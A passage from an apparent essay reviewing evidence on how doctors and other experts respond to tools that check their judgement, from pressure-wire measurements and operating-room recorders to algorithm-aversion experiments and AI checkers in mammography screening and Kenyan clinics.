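When the Italian cardiologists did ask for a measurement, they usually followed it. They placed a stent in 61 of the 875 narrowings with a negative result, and did not treat 82 of the 514 with a positive one. They therefore overrode about one measurement in ten, whereas staff in most hospitals override half or more of drug-safety warnings. Experts who disliked being contradicted would presumably override more measurements than that. But these cardiologists had chosen to measure, probably when they were unsure, so they often had no firm opinion for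 the result to contradict.

Cardiologists behaved differently when the measurement reflected on work they had just finished. In 42 cases, pressure was still too low after the stent was in place, and in 89% of these the cardiologist did nothing further. Perhaps nothing more would have helped, since a diseased artery can have several narrowings. The sample is also small. Still, the measurement came closer to second-guessing the cardiologist in these cases than in the rest of the study.

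Cardiologists with more experience of measuring FFR requested it more often. In the first survey, requests rose from 14% among the least experienced participants to 28% among the most experienced, and in the second from 21% to 37%. The most experienced had presumably been contradicted by FFR most often, so if contradiction put cardiologists off, this group should have requested it least. However, those who were put off may have stopped measuring early and never become experienced. Toth and colleagues also found that experience no longer clearly predicted requests once they adjusted for participants' other characteristics.

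Experience with the wire did not improve participants' judgement by eye. In the second survey, those who had used FFR for more than three years matched the hidden measurement in 60% of their decisions by eye, the same share as those who had never used it. The experienced users were better only at knowing when to request a measurement.

### How fast the same specialty adopted a new stent

Cardiologists took up drug-eluting stents far more quickly. These stents slowly release a drug that prevents scar tissue from growing through the mesh and clogging them, as can happen with ordinary stents. Although a stent is an implant rather than an instrument, it counts here as a manipulation aid because cardiologists use it to carry out the decision to open an artery, not to check whether that decision was right.

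The FDA approved the first drug-eluting stent in April 2003. Rao, Shaw and colleagues (2006), in *Patterns and outcomes of drug-eluting coronary stent use in clinical practice*, examined 408,033 procedures at 383 American sites and found that the share using these stents rose from 19.7% that month to 78.2% in December 2004. By 2005, drug-eluting stents made up over 90% of first stents, according to Krone, Rao and colleagues (2010) in *Acceptance, panic, and partial recovery*.

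There was good evidence for FFR by 2009, when a trial of about 1,000 patients found fewer deaths, heart attacks and repeat procedures within a year if cardiologists placed stents only where the measurement was positive. Yet *Adjunctive Imaging and Physiology During Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* (Medina, Mosarla and colleagues, 2026) found that American cardiologists measured pressure in only about 7% of Medicare patients' procedures between 2016 and 2023.

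Comparing 90% with 7% exaggerates the gap between the two tools, because almost any patient who needs a stent could have a drug-eluting one, but only some need a pressure measurement. The Italian figures allow a fairer comparison. Cardiologists measured pressure in 569 cases where guidelines recommended it and declined in 398, so they used FFR in about 59% of those cases. Their hospitals already measured pressure regularly and had volunteered for a study, so the rate is probably lower in Italy as a whole. Still, 59% is well above the 34.2% that Kouri and colleagues found for voluntary decision support, and it leaves a much smaller gap between the two tools.

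Cardiologists also quickly cut back on the new stents after researchers warned in 2006 that they might cause dangerous clots long after the procedure. The new stents' share of first stents fell to 64%, then recovered to 76% by mid-2009 after better results appeared. So cardiologists' early enthusiasm for the device depended on the evidence.

Could cardiologists have been responding to evidence in the case of FFR too? Several later trials were disappointing:

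- American College of Cardiology's *FLOWER-MI* (2021) reports on 1,171 French patients who had just had a heart attack. Using FFR to decide which of their other arteries to treat brought no significant benefit over using the angiogram.
- *Fractional Flow Reserve to Guide Treatment of Patients* (2021) describes a trial that its safety board stopped early, after 927 patients. Serious events were equally common in both groups. Deaths were 3.7% with FFR and 1.5% without, a difference that chance could explain.
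- American College of Cardiology's *RIPCORD 2* (2022) covers 1,100 patients. Measuring every major artery did not improve quality of life or save money, and it lengthened the average procedure from 42 minutes to 69.

These results give cardiologists today a respectable reason to measure less, but they cannot explain the surveys of 2013 and 2019 or the Italian study, which came earlier. They also have not settled whether cardiologists should measure. *Fractional flow reserve vs angiography to guide percutaneous coronary intervention* (Mangiacapra, Paolucci and colleagues, 2025) pooled data from five trials, leaving out patients for whom FFR was less suitable. Of the patients whose cardiologists used FFR, 12.1% died, had a heart attack or needed another procedure within a year, compared with 14.7% of the others. Deaths did not differ. Most of the difference came from heart attacks caused by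 the procedure, which are rarer when cardiologists place fewer stents. American guidelines still recommend pressure measurement for narrowings of 40% to 69%, as Leonard (2025) notes in *Top Things to Know*.

A cardiologist who judges by eye will place more stents than necessary, but the evidence that this shortens patients' lives is weak, so disagreeing with FFR in the surveys is not the same as harming a patient.

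### Payment, effort and other differences between the two

The two tools affect cardiologists' pay differently, and this difference is hard to remove from the comparison. A cardiologist who switches to a drug-eluting stent still does the procedure, but a pressure measurement (FFR) may show that the procedure is unnecessary, which means less income for anyone paid per procedure. In the five pooled trials, cardiologists treated 45.1% of vessels when they relied on the angiogram and 30.2% when they used FFR.

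Hospitals' finances were more mixed. AAPC's *Carriers Plan Massive Take-Backs* reports that from July 2003 Medicare paid hospitals about $5,000 for placing a drug-eluting stent in an outpatient, nearly three times the rate under the codes they had used before. But a forecast listed by Stanford Health Care predicted that a hospital would lose about $5 million a year on the new stents even after a proposed increase in payment, mainly because fewer patients would have bypass surgery. Use of the stents grew even though hospitals had some reason to resist them.

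Payment rules seem to affect how often cardiologists test. In Poland, use of FFR rose from 1.6% of angiograms in 2014 to 9.2% in 2025. *Temporal Trends in Coronary Physiology Testing and Intravascular Imaging Adoption in Poland* (2025) notes that the rise coincided with new payment rules and guidelines. Japan went further in April 2018 by making evidence of restricted blood flow a condition of payment for planned procedures. Testing then increased and planned procedures fell.

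The first international survey is valuable because cardiologists earned nothing by choosing a particular answer, yet still relied mainly on their eyes. Money could have influenced them indirectly, however. A cardiologist who has spent 15 years in a system that pays for placing stents, but not for questioning whether they are needed, may answer an online survey out of habit.

Fear of lawsuits also encouraged doctors to use the stents. One cardiologist told The Hospitalist that doctors had to weigh the legal risk of withholding what had become the standard treatment, even from patients who would gain little from it. The benefit of using a stent was also easier to notice than the benefit of withholding one, since fewer patients came back with a blocked artery.

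The two tools also differ in the effort they require. A drug-eluting stent goes in just like an ordinary one, while FFR needs an extra wire and usually a drug. touchCARDIO attributes FFR's low use largely to this burden, contrary to what the Italian cardiologists said about their own cases. The drug-free pressure ratio partly tested this explanation. Requests rose by 8 percentage points when it was available in an online survey, where neither method took any effort.

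Software can now estimate FFR from the angiogram itself, with no wire and no drug, and *Angiography-Based Physiology to Guide Coronary Revascularization* (2026) describes a trial of one such method at 37 European sites. Uptake of this software will be a better test of whether effort or confidence in their own judgement kept cardiologists from measuring FFR. They should use it readily if effort was the obstacle, but if confidence was, they will still go without the estimate unless hospitals set it to appear on every angiogram. They would then receive an unrequested second opinion, as doctors do from drug warnings, and their override rate may well rise above one in ten.

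### Electronic records and decision support

In a survey published in 2008, Zhiping Walter and Melissa Succi Lopez tried to measure directly how far American physicians felt second-guessed by two kinds of software, electronic medical records and decision support. They measured *perceived threat to professional autonomy*, meaning how far a physician believes that using a system would reduce their control over their work. Physicians rated how strongly they agreed, for example, that the system would give them less control over clinical decisions or would let people who don't treat patients monitor those decisions.

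Physicians who felt more threatened thought the software less useful and were less inclined to use it. The link seems to have been stronger for decision support than for records, as the hypothesis about second-guessing predicts. Even so, a stronger link does not by itself mean more resistance. Suppose, with invented numbers on a seven-point scale, that

willingness to use records = 6 − 0.2 × threat

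willingness to use decision support = 6 − 0.5 × threat

An increase in perceived threat reduces physicians' willingness to use decision support more than twice as much as it reduces their willingness to use records. But if they rated the threat from records at 4 and the threat from decision support at 1, their willingness would be 5.2 for records and 5.5 for decision support. Comparing resistance to the two tools therefore requires the average threat rating for each, as well as how strongly threat affects willingness.

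The survey had other limits. It measured perceived threat and willingness to use the software with the same questionnaire, so a physician who simply disliked a product could have rated it poorly on both. It also measured intention to use the software rather than actual use. Finally, an electronic record stores information rather than helping physicians work with their hands, and it makes their decisions far easier for managers to inspect, which may be why the survey's questions about monitoring made sense for both systems.

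In 2015, Pouyan Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues also found that physicians in Malaysia who saw decision support as a threat to their autonomy were less willing to adopt it. Because the study covered only decision support, it cannot show whether this perceived threat matters more for decision support than for other tools. An earlier survey by some of the same researchers found that physicians who had been involved in planning a system were more willing to use it, as Freidson's theory would predict.

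Later uptake figures can't show whether physicians resisted decision support more than electronic records, because the government paid them to adopt both. In 2009 Congress agreed to pay American physicians up to $44,000 each through Medicare for adopting electronic records and using them in specified ways. One early condition was that they switch on at least one decision-support rule, so nearly every practice that took the money acquired both tools together, whatever its doctors thought of either.

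### Recorders in operating rooms

Surgeons who already work with robots have also begun to use recording systems. The best known is the OR Black Box, which the surgeon Teodor Grantcharov developed in Toronto and named after aircraft flight recorders. It records video of the room and the inside of the patient's body, along with sound and vital signs. Analysts, and increasingly software, look for technical errors, distractions and lapses in teamwork. In an early report on 132 keyhole operations, the median was 20 errors per operation, most of them small and harmless to the patient.

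A recorder is a tool for checking surgeons' judgement after the operation. It exposes them more than a checklist does, because it can preserve a mistake that nobody in the room noticed. If surgeons dislike scrutiny, we would expect them to dislike recorders most.

Many have accepted the recorder, on terms that removed most of the personal risk. The system blurs faces and alters voices, hospitals delete the original recordings after about a month, and managers promise to use the results for improvement, not discipline. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, which also has surgical robots, was an early American user. Staff interviewed in Ottawa before a recorder arrived there generally supported the idea but worried about privacy and lawsuits.

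Similar terms worked elsewhere. A hospital on Long Island installed cameras so that outside auditors could check whether surgical teams were going through the checklist. The images were too blurred to identify anyone, and the auditors reported results for each room, not each person. Frank Overdyk and colleagues reported in 2016 that teams followed the checklist better in rooms randomly chosen to receive this feedback. In Michigan, 20 surgeons who perform weight-loss operations volunteered to have their skill judged. Each sent in a video of their own choosing, which other surgeons rated without knowing whose it was. John Birkmeyer and colleagues reported in 2013 that patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons had complications in 14.5% of operations, compared with 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter.

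The Korean Medical Association fought a 2021 South Korean law that lacked such terms, both before and after it passed. The law followed scandals in which unqualified people had operated on unconscious patients. It requires hospitals to film operations under general anaesthetic if the patient asks, and investigators and courts can obtain the footage. The association argued that cameras would make surgeons overcautious and drive young doctors out of surgery. Korean surgeons had meanwhile been using robots since 2005, and had become some of the world's most active robotic surgeons.

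In these cases, surgeons' reactions depended heavily on who would see the result and what those viewers could do with it. Korean surgeons objected to footage that could be used to convict them, while the Michigan surgeons sought their colleagues' opinions of their technique. Freidson's distinction between colleagues and outsiders fits this difference better than scrutiny alone does, since both groups had their work scrutinized.

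The cameras and robots are still only loosely comparable. Surgeons or their hospitals chose the robots, while a legislature imposed the Korean cameras. The cameras also film nurses, anaesthetists and undressed patients, all of whom may object for their own reasons. This comparison, too, does not control for payment. Korea's national insurance did not cover most robotic operations, so hospitals could charge patients several times the ordinary price, whereas they earn nothing from the cameras.

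## Experiments on how experts treat advice

Experiments avoid many of the differences that confuse comparisons between real tools, such as surgical robots and operating-room cameras. But most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers, not professionals.

### Advice from people and from algorithms

Knowing more about a subject can make people less willing to follow a useful rule. In *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986), baseball experts, who were fans rather than professionals, lost accuracy by neglecting a rule that was right 70% of the time. They were also more confident than participants who knew less. In a companion experiment, participants guessed which students had graduated with honours, and those who could earn money for accuracy followed the rule less than those who could not. They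 seem to have looked for a method that was right more than 70% of the time and not found one. The result shows that people can reject a rule because they are trying hard to be right. Dislike of machines can't explain the rejection, since the rule was a single sentence.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested whether people discount algorithms in particular. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a final estimate. The researchers calculated

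weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, hears another person's estimate of 163 and changes their guess to 149 has moved 6 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, giving it a weight of 30%. People typically give advice a weight of 30–35%, although they would usually do better to move halfway.

In one experiment, 202 lay people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. All received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Those who thought it came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 45%, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. However, *In Praise of Computation* (2025) found people about equally divided when they chose between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings.

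The same researchers compared 301 lay people with 70 professionals who worked on American national security, most of them for the government. Both groups guessed the man's weight and estimated the probability of three events, including Britain giving formal notice that it would leave the European Union. Lay people again relied more on the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, less than the usual 30%. The gap between the two groups was about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly twice the overall effect of whether the advice came from an algorithm or from people.

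The professionals did not listen to people more than to algorithms. Their behaviour looks more like a general reluctance to revise their own judgement, which fits the hypothesis about second-guessing better than a dislike of machines does. This reluctance also made their forecasts less accurate. The two groups forecast about equally well with human advice, but the lay people did better with algorithmic advice. This comparison rests on only three forecasts, though, and the advice was badly wrong on one of them. The professionals were also older than the lay people and nearly all men, so expertise may not be the only reason for the difference.

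Military cadets also treated advice from AI and humans alike. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. The cadets then heard a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. They changed it almost equally often for the AI and the analyst, and a little over half as often as 702 young members of the public did. The adviser's testing mattered more. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when told that testing was still going on.

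The cadets had good reason to keep their own answers. In practice rounds they had been right 77% of the time, while the public had managed 52%, barely better than a coin toss. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8% chance of switching to it, compared with 18% for the public. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. But the number of trials suggests that this figure includes people whose first answer already agreed with the AI, so it is a poor measure of resistance. The cadets were trainees, and the researchers had surveyed the public three years earlier.

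In 2021, Susanne Gaube and colleagues reported an experiment in which 265 practising physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with the help of written advice. Human experts had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it carried the AI label, whereas physicians from other specialties did not. Yet wrong advice made both groups' diagnoses worse, whichever label it had. A survey of the radiologists' opinions would therefore have overstated how much the label affected their diagnoses.

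### Advice that competes with the expert's own answer

People are less likely to choose an algorithm over their own judgement than over someone else's. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, 403 online participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Participants had equal confidence in the algorithm in both cases, so the gap came from how they saw themselves. This is some of the best evidence that competition with one's own judgement causes resistance, although two thirds still chose the algorithm over their own estimate, and the participants were not experts.

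Professionals react similarly once they have committed to an answer. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Some saw the AI's findings straight away, while others had to record a provisional reading first. Those who had recorded a reading agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Everyone used the same AI, so only the timing made its findings a second opinion. The sample was small, but few experiments with professionals come so close to isolating second-guessing.

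Experts also see drug warnings and the output of mammography software after making their own decision. This order protects their independence, but on this evidence it also makes them less receptive to the advice.

Whether the advice agrees with the expert matters too. Anna Bashkirova and Dario Krpan found in 2024 that psychologists trusted an AI system's recommendations about patients more, and accepted them more often, when these matched their own judgements. The difference in trust is more informative than the difference in acceptance, since accepting advice you already agree with requires no change of mind. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

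This need not be vanity, because agreement is evidence that a tool works. Suppose a psychologist makes yes-or-no judgements, and thinks a new tool is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 60% of the time). The psychologist believes they are right 80% of the time themselves, and that the tool's errors have nothing to do with their own. The chance that the two disagree is then

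good tool: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

poor tool: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44

After one disagreement, the probability that the tool is good falls from 50% to 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.44), or 37%. A psychologist who is right 60% of the time should lower it only to 47%. So even a logical expert should trust a tool less after a disagreement, but an overconfident one will reject good tools too quickly. Since clinicians' confidence is only weakly related to their accuracy, many probably make this mistake without resenting the tool.

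### Errors and the last word

People also lose faith in an algorithm quickly when they see it make mistakes. In the first of five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people in a university laboratory used business students' application files to predict how well the students had done. Some first saw 15 of a statistical model's predictions alongside the true results. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would earn them a bonus of up to $10.

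The model was more accurate than the participants, but those who had seen it perform chose it less often than those who had not. Average confidence in the model was 3.0 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no predictions, and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own, larger errors did not reliably reduce people's confidence in themselves. Across the five studies, participants who saw both sets of predictions were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better.

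The model had a modest advantage with the business students, missing by about 23 percentile points on average while participants missed by about 27. That difference would be hard to notice over 15 predictions. But the effect also appeared in a task about airline passengers, where the model's errors were half as large as people's.

Logg and colleagues point out that participants in these studies who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were indifferent, though other researchers often cite the studies as proof that people dislike algorithms. This may help explain why lay people in experiments accept algorithms that professionals reject at work. Professionals have more chances to see a tool make mistakes, as some of the Pittsburgh doctors did with the heart-attack score.

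In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), the same team again had participants choose between their own predictions and a model's, and found that those who could slightly adjust the model's predictions were more likely to choose it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with a model that predicted how many bicycles people would hire in an hour.

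| Task | Chose the model when they could not change it | Chose the model when they could adjust it |
|---|---|---|
| Students' test scores, laboratory | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 points) |
| States' airline passengers, online | 47% | 75% (by up to 5 ranks) |
| Students' test scores, online | 47% | 71% (up to 10 points), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) |
| Bicycle hire, online | 51% | 74% (by up to 50 bicycles) |

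The size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected people's willingness to use the model. Those who could move a prediction by two points moved it by 1.3 on average. They seem to have wanted some say in the result more than they wanted to correct the model. People were equally willing to use the model when they could replace any 10 of its 20 predictions, but in the airline task they were no more accurate than those who had to accept or reject the model whole. Restricting people to small adjustments limited how much a bad override could reduce accuracy.

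Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether people would accept the model more readily if they could see how it worked. Half of the participants saw graphs of how temperature, time of day and other facts changed its predictions. Of those who saw them, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Participants saw the graphs only once and may not have studied them, but the result gives little support to the idea that experts resist tools mainly because they can't see how the tools work.

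None of these participants were professionals, and the results are hard to reconcile with hospital records. Doctors dismiss half or more of many kinds of drug warning, even though they keep the final decision, which should make the warnings acceptable. One possible reason is that the experiments mostly measured whether participants chose in advance to use the model, whereas drug warnings appear unrequested. Experts may be more willing to adopt a tool if they keep control, but no more likely to follow its advice.

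### Scores in college admissions

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in the admissions office of a selective American university, a setting that avoided most of the artificiality of the laboratory. The university gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, which estimated how likely the applicant was to be admitted, based on the university's past decisions. The researchers built two models of about equal accuracy, which gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants, and chose at random which model's score the officers would see.

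The officers admitted 4.4% of these disputed applicants when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one, a difference that could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the score shown had little effect on the officers' decisions. But the margin of error, from a fall of 0.2 percentage points to a rise of 1.1, is wide for such a selective university. A rise of 1.1 points would increase an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. In addition, the two scores were only one step apart in 45% of the disputed cases, though larger gaps showed no consistent pattern.

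Applicants with higher scores were much more likely to get in, but this doesn't show that officers used the scores. The models imitated the university's earlier decisions, so their scores would match new ones even if nobody looked at them. The experiment also doesn't show that officers resented the scores, since they had recommendation letters that the models lacked, and the university meant the scores only as a rough guide to which files deserved attention. Every application had a score, so the experiment cannot show whether officers would have decided differently without them.

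### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

If experts tire of having their judgement questioned, they may listen more to a tool that questions it less often. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this with 455 online participants who made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. Participants picked an option and could switch after seeing the AI's advice. Half received advice on every decision. The others learned that the AI would advise only when its input seemed useful, and on two decisions it displayed "No advice available."

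In the last two decisions, the AI always recommended a different option from the one the participant had picked. The 115 participants who rated their financial skill most highly followed this advice in 38.2% of responses if the AI had always given advice, and in 53.3% if it had sometimes given none. Among everyone else, the figures were 73.4% and 68.1%, a fall that may be due to chance. The self-rated experts also found the decisions less mentally tiring when the AI sometimes gave no advice.

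The participants were confident amateurs. Their reluctance to switch was not always a mistake, because each decision had two equally good options, and someone who had already picked one gained nothing by switching to the other. The two AIs also differed in more than how much advice they gave. On the two decisions where the selective AI gave no advice, the other AI recommended an alternative even to people who had chosen well, and this needless contradiction may have made its users less receptive. The result still fits the hospital records, in which doctors overrode well-targeted warnings much less often than general ones.

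### Reputation and blame

An expert may privately welcome advice but worry about how asking for it looks. In a 2025 study by Haiyang Yang and colleagues, 276 practising clinicians each read about a doctor making a medical decision. They rated the doctor's clinical skill at 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the story mentioned no AI, 5.0 when the doctor used generative AI to check a decision, and 3.8 when the doctor relied on it as the main way of deciding. The same clinicians thought generative AI could make doctors more accurate.

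These ratings give doctors a reason to avoid AI advice even if they don't mind it themselves. But colleagues penalised the doctor less for using AI as a check on judgement than for letting it lead. The experiment did not include a doctor who used a robot, but in prostate surgery, at least, patients sought out surgeons who had one.

HealthExec's *Patients view docs using CDS tools as less capable* describes University of Missouri experiments in which people thought less of doctors who used a diagnostic aid. Participants also held those doctors less responsible when the patient came to harm.

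That protection depends on following the advice. In Brown University's experiment, mock jurors were harshest on the radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had found. But when they were told how often such AI findings were false alarms, the share siding with the patient fell from nearly three quarters to just under half. The same information helped the radiologist much less in a second scenario, about a missed lung cancer. Radiologists therefore have some reason to want a tool's error rate recorded with its findings.

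### When experts follow wrong advice

Experts also accept advice that they should reject. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
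|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong, although people who dislike being second-guessed would be expected to spot these errors quickly. They saw the suggestion while they were still forming a view, so they had no earlier reading for it to contradict. The veterinary radiologists in Fogliato's study agreed with the AI more when they saw its findings first, which suggests that this timing matters.

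The very experienced radiologists were less easily misled by bad advice because they discounted it. The national-security professionals also gave advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate when the advice was good. Whether experts should discount advice therefore depends on how good the advice is, which they often cannot judge.

More reliable tools may make over-reliance worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors from over-reliance when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has seen a tool succeed 500 times has little reason to check it the next time.

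Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues ran an experiment with professional radiologists and found that AI predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same X-ray, so when the AI agreed with them, they took this as stronger confirmation than it was.

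### No comparison with manual help

These experiments provide evidence that people resist advice more when it competes with a judgement they have already made. None of them included a tool that extends the hands, so they cannot show that surgeons resist such advice more than they resist a robotic arm.

Few experiments have studied tools that check people without advising them. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025), laboratory participants reported a private die roll that determined their pay, knowing that a person or a machine might check the report and fine them for lying. They cheated about equally under either checker when they knew the rules for checking, but more under the machine when the rules were vague. The experiment measured honesty rather than willingness to accept a check, but it suggests that people's response to a machine that checks them depends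 partly on whether they know how it works.

Advice and manual help are hard to compare, partly because it is hard to find a measure that applies to both. Weight on advice measures how far people move their estimate towards the advice they receive, so it can't be used for a robotic arm, which offers no estimate. Price would work for both. Researchers could pay surgeons for good results on a simulated operation and ask how much of that payment they would give up for a steadier instrument, and how much for a second opinion on where to cut. If the two tools improved results equally and surgeons consistently offered less for the second opinion, that would be direct evidence for the hypothesis.

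## AI systems that check professionals' work

Doctors, programmers and scientists now have two kinds of AI tool at work. An *AI checker* reviews a person's work or decision. Other AI tools do some of the work, such as writing a doctor's notes or a programmer's code. These labour-saving tools don't comment on anyone's judgement, though they aren't strictly manipulation aids because they handle words rather than instruments. Comparing them with AI checkers is in one way easier than comparing a robot with a checklist, because both kinds of AI tool are software and often run on the same models.

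### Taking notes and helping with diagnosis

American hospitals were quick to buy AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) covers hospitals that use patient-record software from Epic, a leading supplier. According to TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools*, 62.6% of these hospitals had an AI scribe by June 2025, and adoption was higher at hospitals with heavier workloads and stronger finances.

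In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 1,342 physicians listed the AI tools they used in their practice, and 1,183 had answered a similar question in 2024.

| What physicians use AI for | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
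| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

More physicians use AI for paperwork than for diagnosis, as the hypothesis about second-guessing predicts. But use for diagnosis grew by a slightly larger percentage than use for visit notes. The survey also grouped tools that suggest a diagnosis with tools that contradict the doctor's own, and some physicians may have had no diagnostic tool available. Respondents expected AI to help most with efficiency and diagnostic ability, so few seem to reject diagnostic AI on principle.

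Many doctors who have an AI scribe often don't use it. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) describes an academic health system that offered one to more than 2,400 clinicians on the same day in January 2025. Ten weeks later, 20.1% of visit notes included AI-drafted text. In a 2026 study of more than 1,800 clinicians with scribes, reported by RheumNow, only 32% used them in over half of their visits, although those who did saved the most time.

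British family doctors have been even slower to adopt AI scribes. In August 2025, according to *Ambient AI in primary care*, 14% of 1,003 respondents used one and 46% had no plans to. Nearly a third of the users said it made errors often or always. Doctors can leave a tool unused even when it does not second-guess them, and uptake of scribes in this survey was no higher than that of the voluntary decision support that Kouri and colleagues reviewed.

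### Objecting after a radiologist clears a scan

In Germany's breast-screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either suspects cancer, they discuss the case with a senior colleague. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of AI in this programme. The study ran from July 2021 to February 2023 and covered 12 sites, 119 radiologists and about 462,000 women.

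The software, made by the German company Vara, tags more than half of the scans as normal before anyone reads them. It also rates a few as highly suspicious, but doesn't show that rating at first. An alert appears only if the radiologist reads one of these scans and calls it clear. The alert marks the suspicious place and prompts them to look again. They can then change their reading or reject the alert.

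| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Women whose scans at least one radiologist read with the software | 260,739 |
| Scans that the software rated highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Alerts shown after a radiologist called the scan clear | 2,233 |
| Alerts that the radiologist accepted | 1,077 |
| Women recalled for more tests as a result | 541 |
| Cancers found among them | 204 |

Radiologists rejected 52% of the alerts, about as often as doctors override many drug warnings. But each radiologist saw only about 20 alerts on average over the whole study, or one a month. They also seem to have considered the alerts. The median reading time was 99 seconds for scans with an alert, compared with 30 seconds for scans with neither a tag nor an alert, though suspicious scans probably take longer anyway.

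Of the women recalled because of an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. Finding out how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts had pointed to a real cancer would take two to three years of follow-up. Without that figure, the 48% acceptance rate could reflect either good judgement or stubbornness.

With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, after adjustment for differences between the groups. They also recalled slightly fewer women. The study was not randomised, and Vara's staff were among the researchers. Much of the increase came from very early cancers confined to the milk ducts, some of which might never have caused harm.

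Radiologists could choose, scan by scan, whether to use Vara's software. The published counts imply that they used it for about 40% of readings. Some used it to read the scans it had tagged normal, then switched to their old program for the rest, where an alert from Vara's software might have contradicted them.

The researchers found that radiologists had practical reasons for reading some scans without Vara's program, although doing so looks like avoidance. The older programs could enlarge all four pictures at once, which Vara's could not do at first, and notes made in one program did not display properly in another during discussions with colleagues. Vara's software also rated 1.6% of the scans read without it as highly suspicious, compared with 1.5% of those read with it, so radiologists were not avoiding many likely disagreements by reading without it.

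The researchers describe no campaign to raise use apart from standard training. But the software sped up radiologists' work as well as checking it. They could sort the scans tagged normal into a separate list and read them one after another, in a median of 16 seconds each. Some may have tolerated the alerts because the list saved them time.

A randomised Swedish trial, MASAI, has since tested a different arrangement, using AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read a scan and to mark suspicious places for them. Its final results, published in January 2026, cover about 106,000 women. With AI, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings, compared with 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial strengthens the case for AI in screening, but it did not test how radiologists respond when software contradicts a verdict they have already given.

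### Penda Health's AI Consult

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a clinician with three years of training and a year's internship. Since 2024 these clinicians have had an AI checker called AI Consult, which uses one of OpenAI's large language models.

In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians pressed a button to ask for comments on a case. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that by September 2024, use ranged from 40.7% of consultations at one clinic to 80.6% at another. These rates are well above the 20.1% for AI scribes in the American health system, but they took longer to reach. After ten weeks, clinicians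 were using AI Consult in only about a tenth of visits.

Users mostly asked the tool for help with difficult cases and skipped it when a case looked familiar. Obong'o and colleagues concluded that overconfident users are likely to skip a tool they have to ask for help. Cardiologists who felt sure of their reading of an angiogram skipped the pressure wire for much the same reason.

The second version, introduced in January 2025, automatically reads the notes so far whenever a clinician moves from one part of the record to the next. A green tick means the AI found no problem, and a yellow bell means it has advice the clinician may open. A red alert interrupts the visit until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician can leave the plan unchanged.

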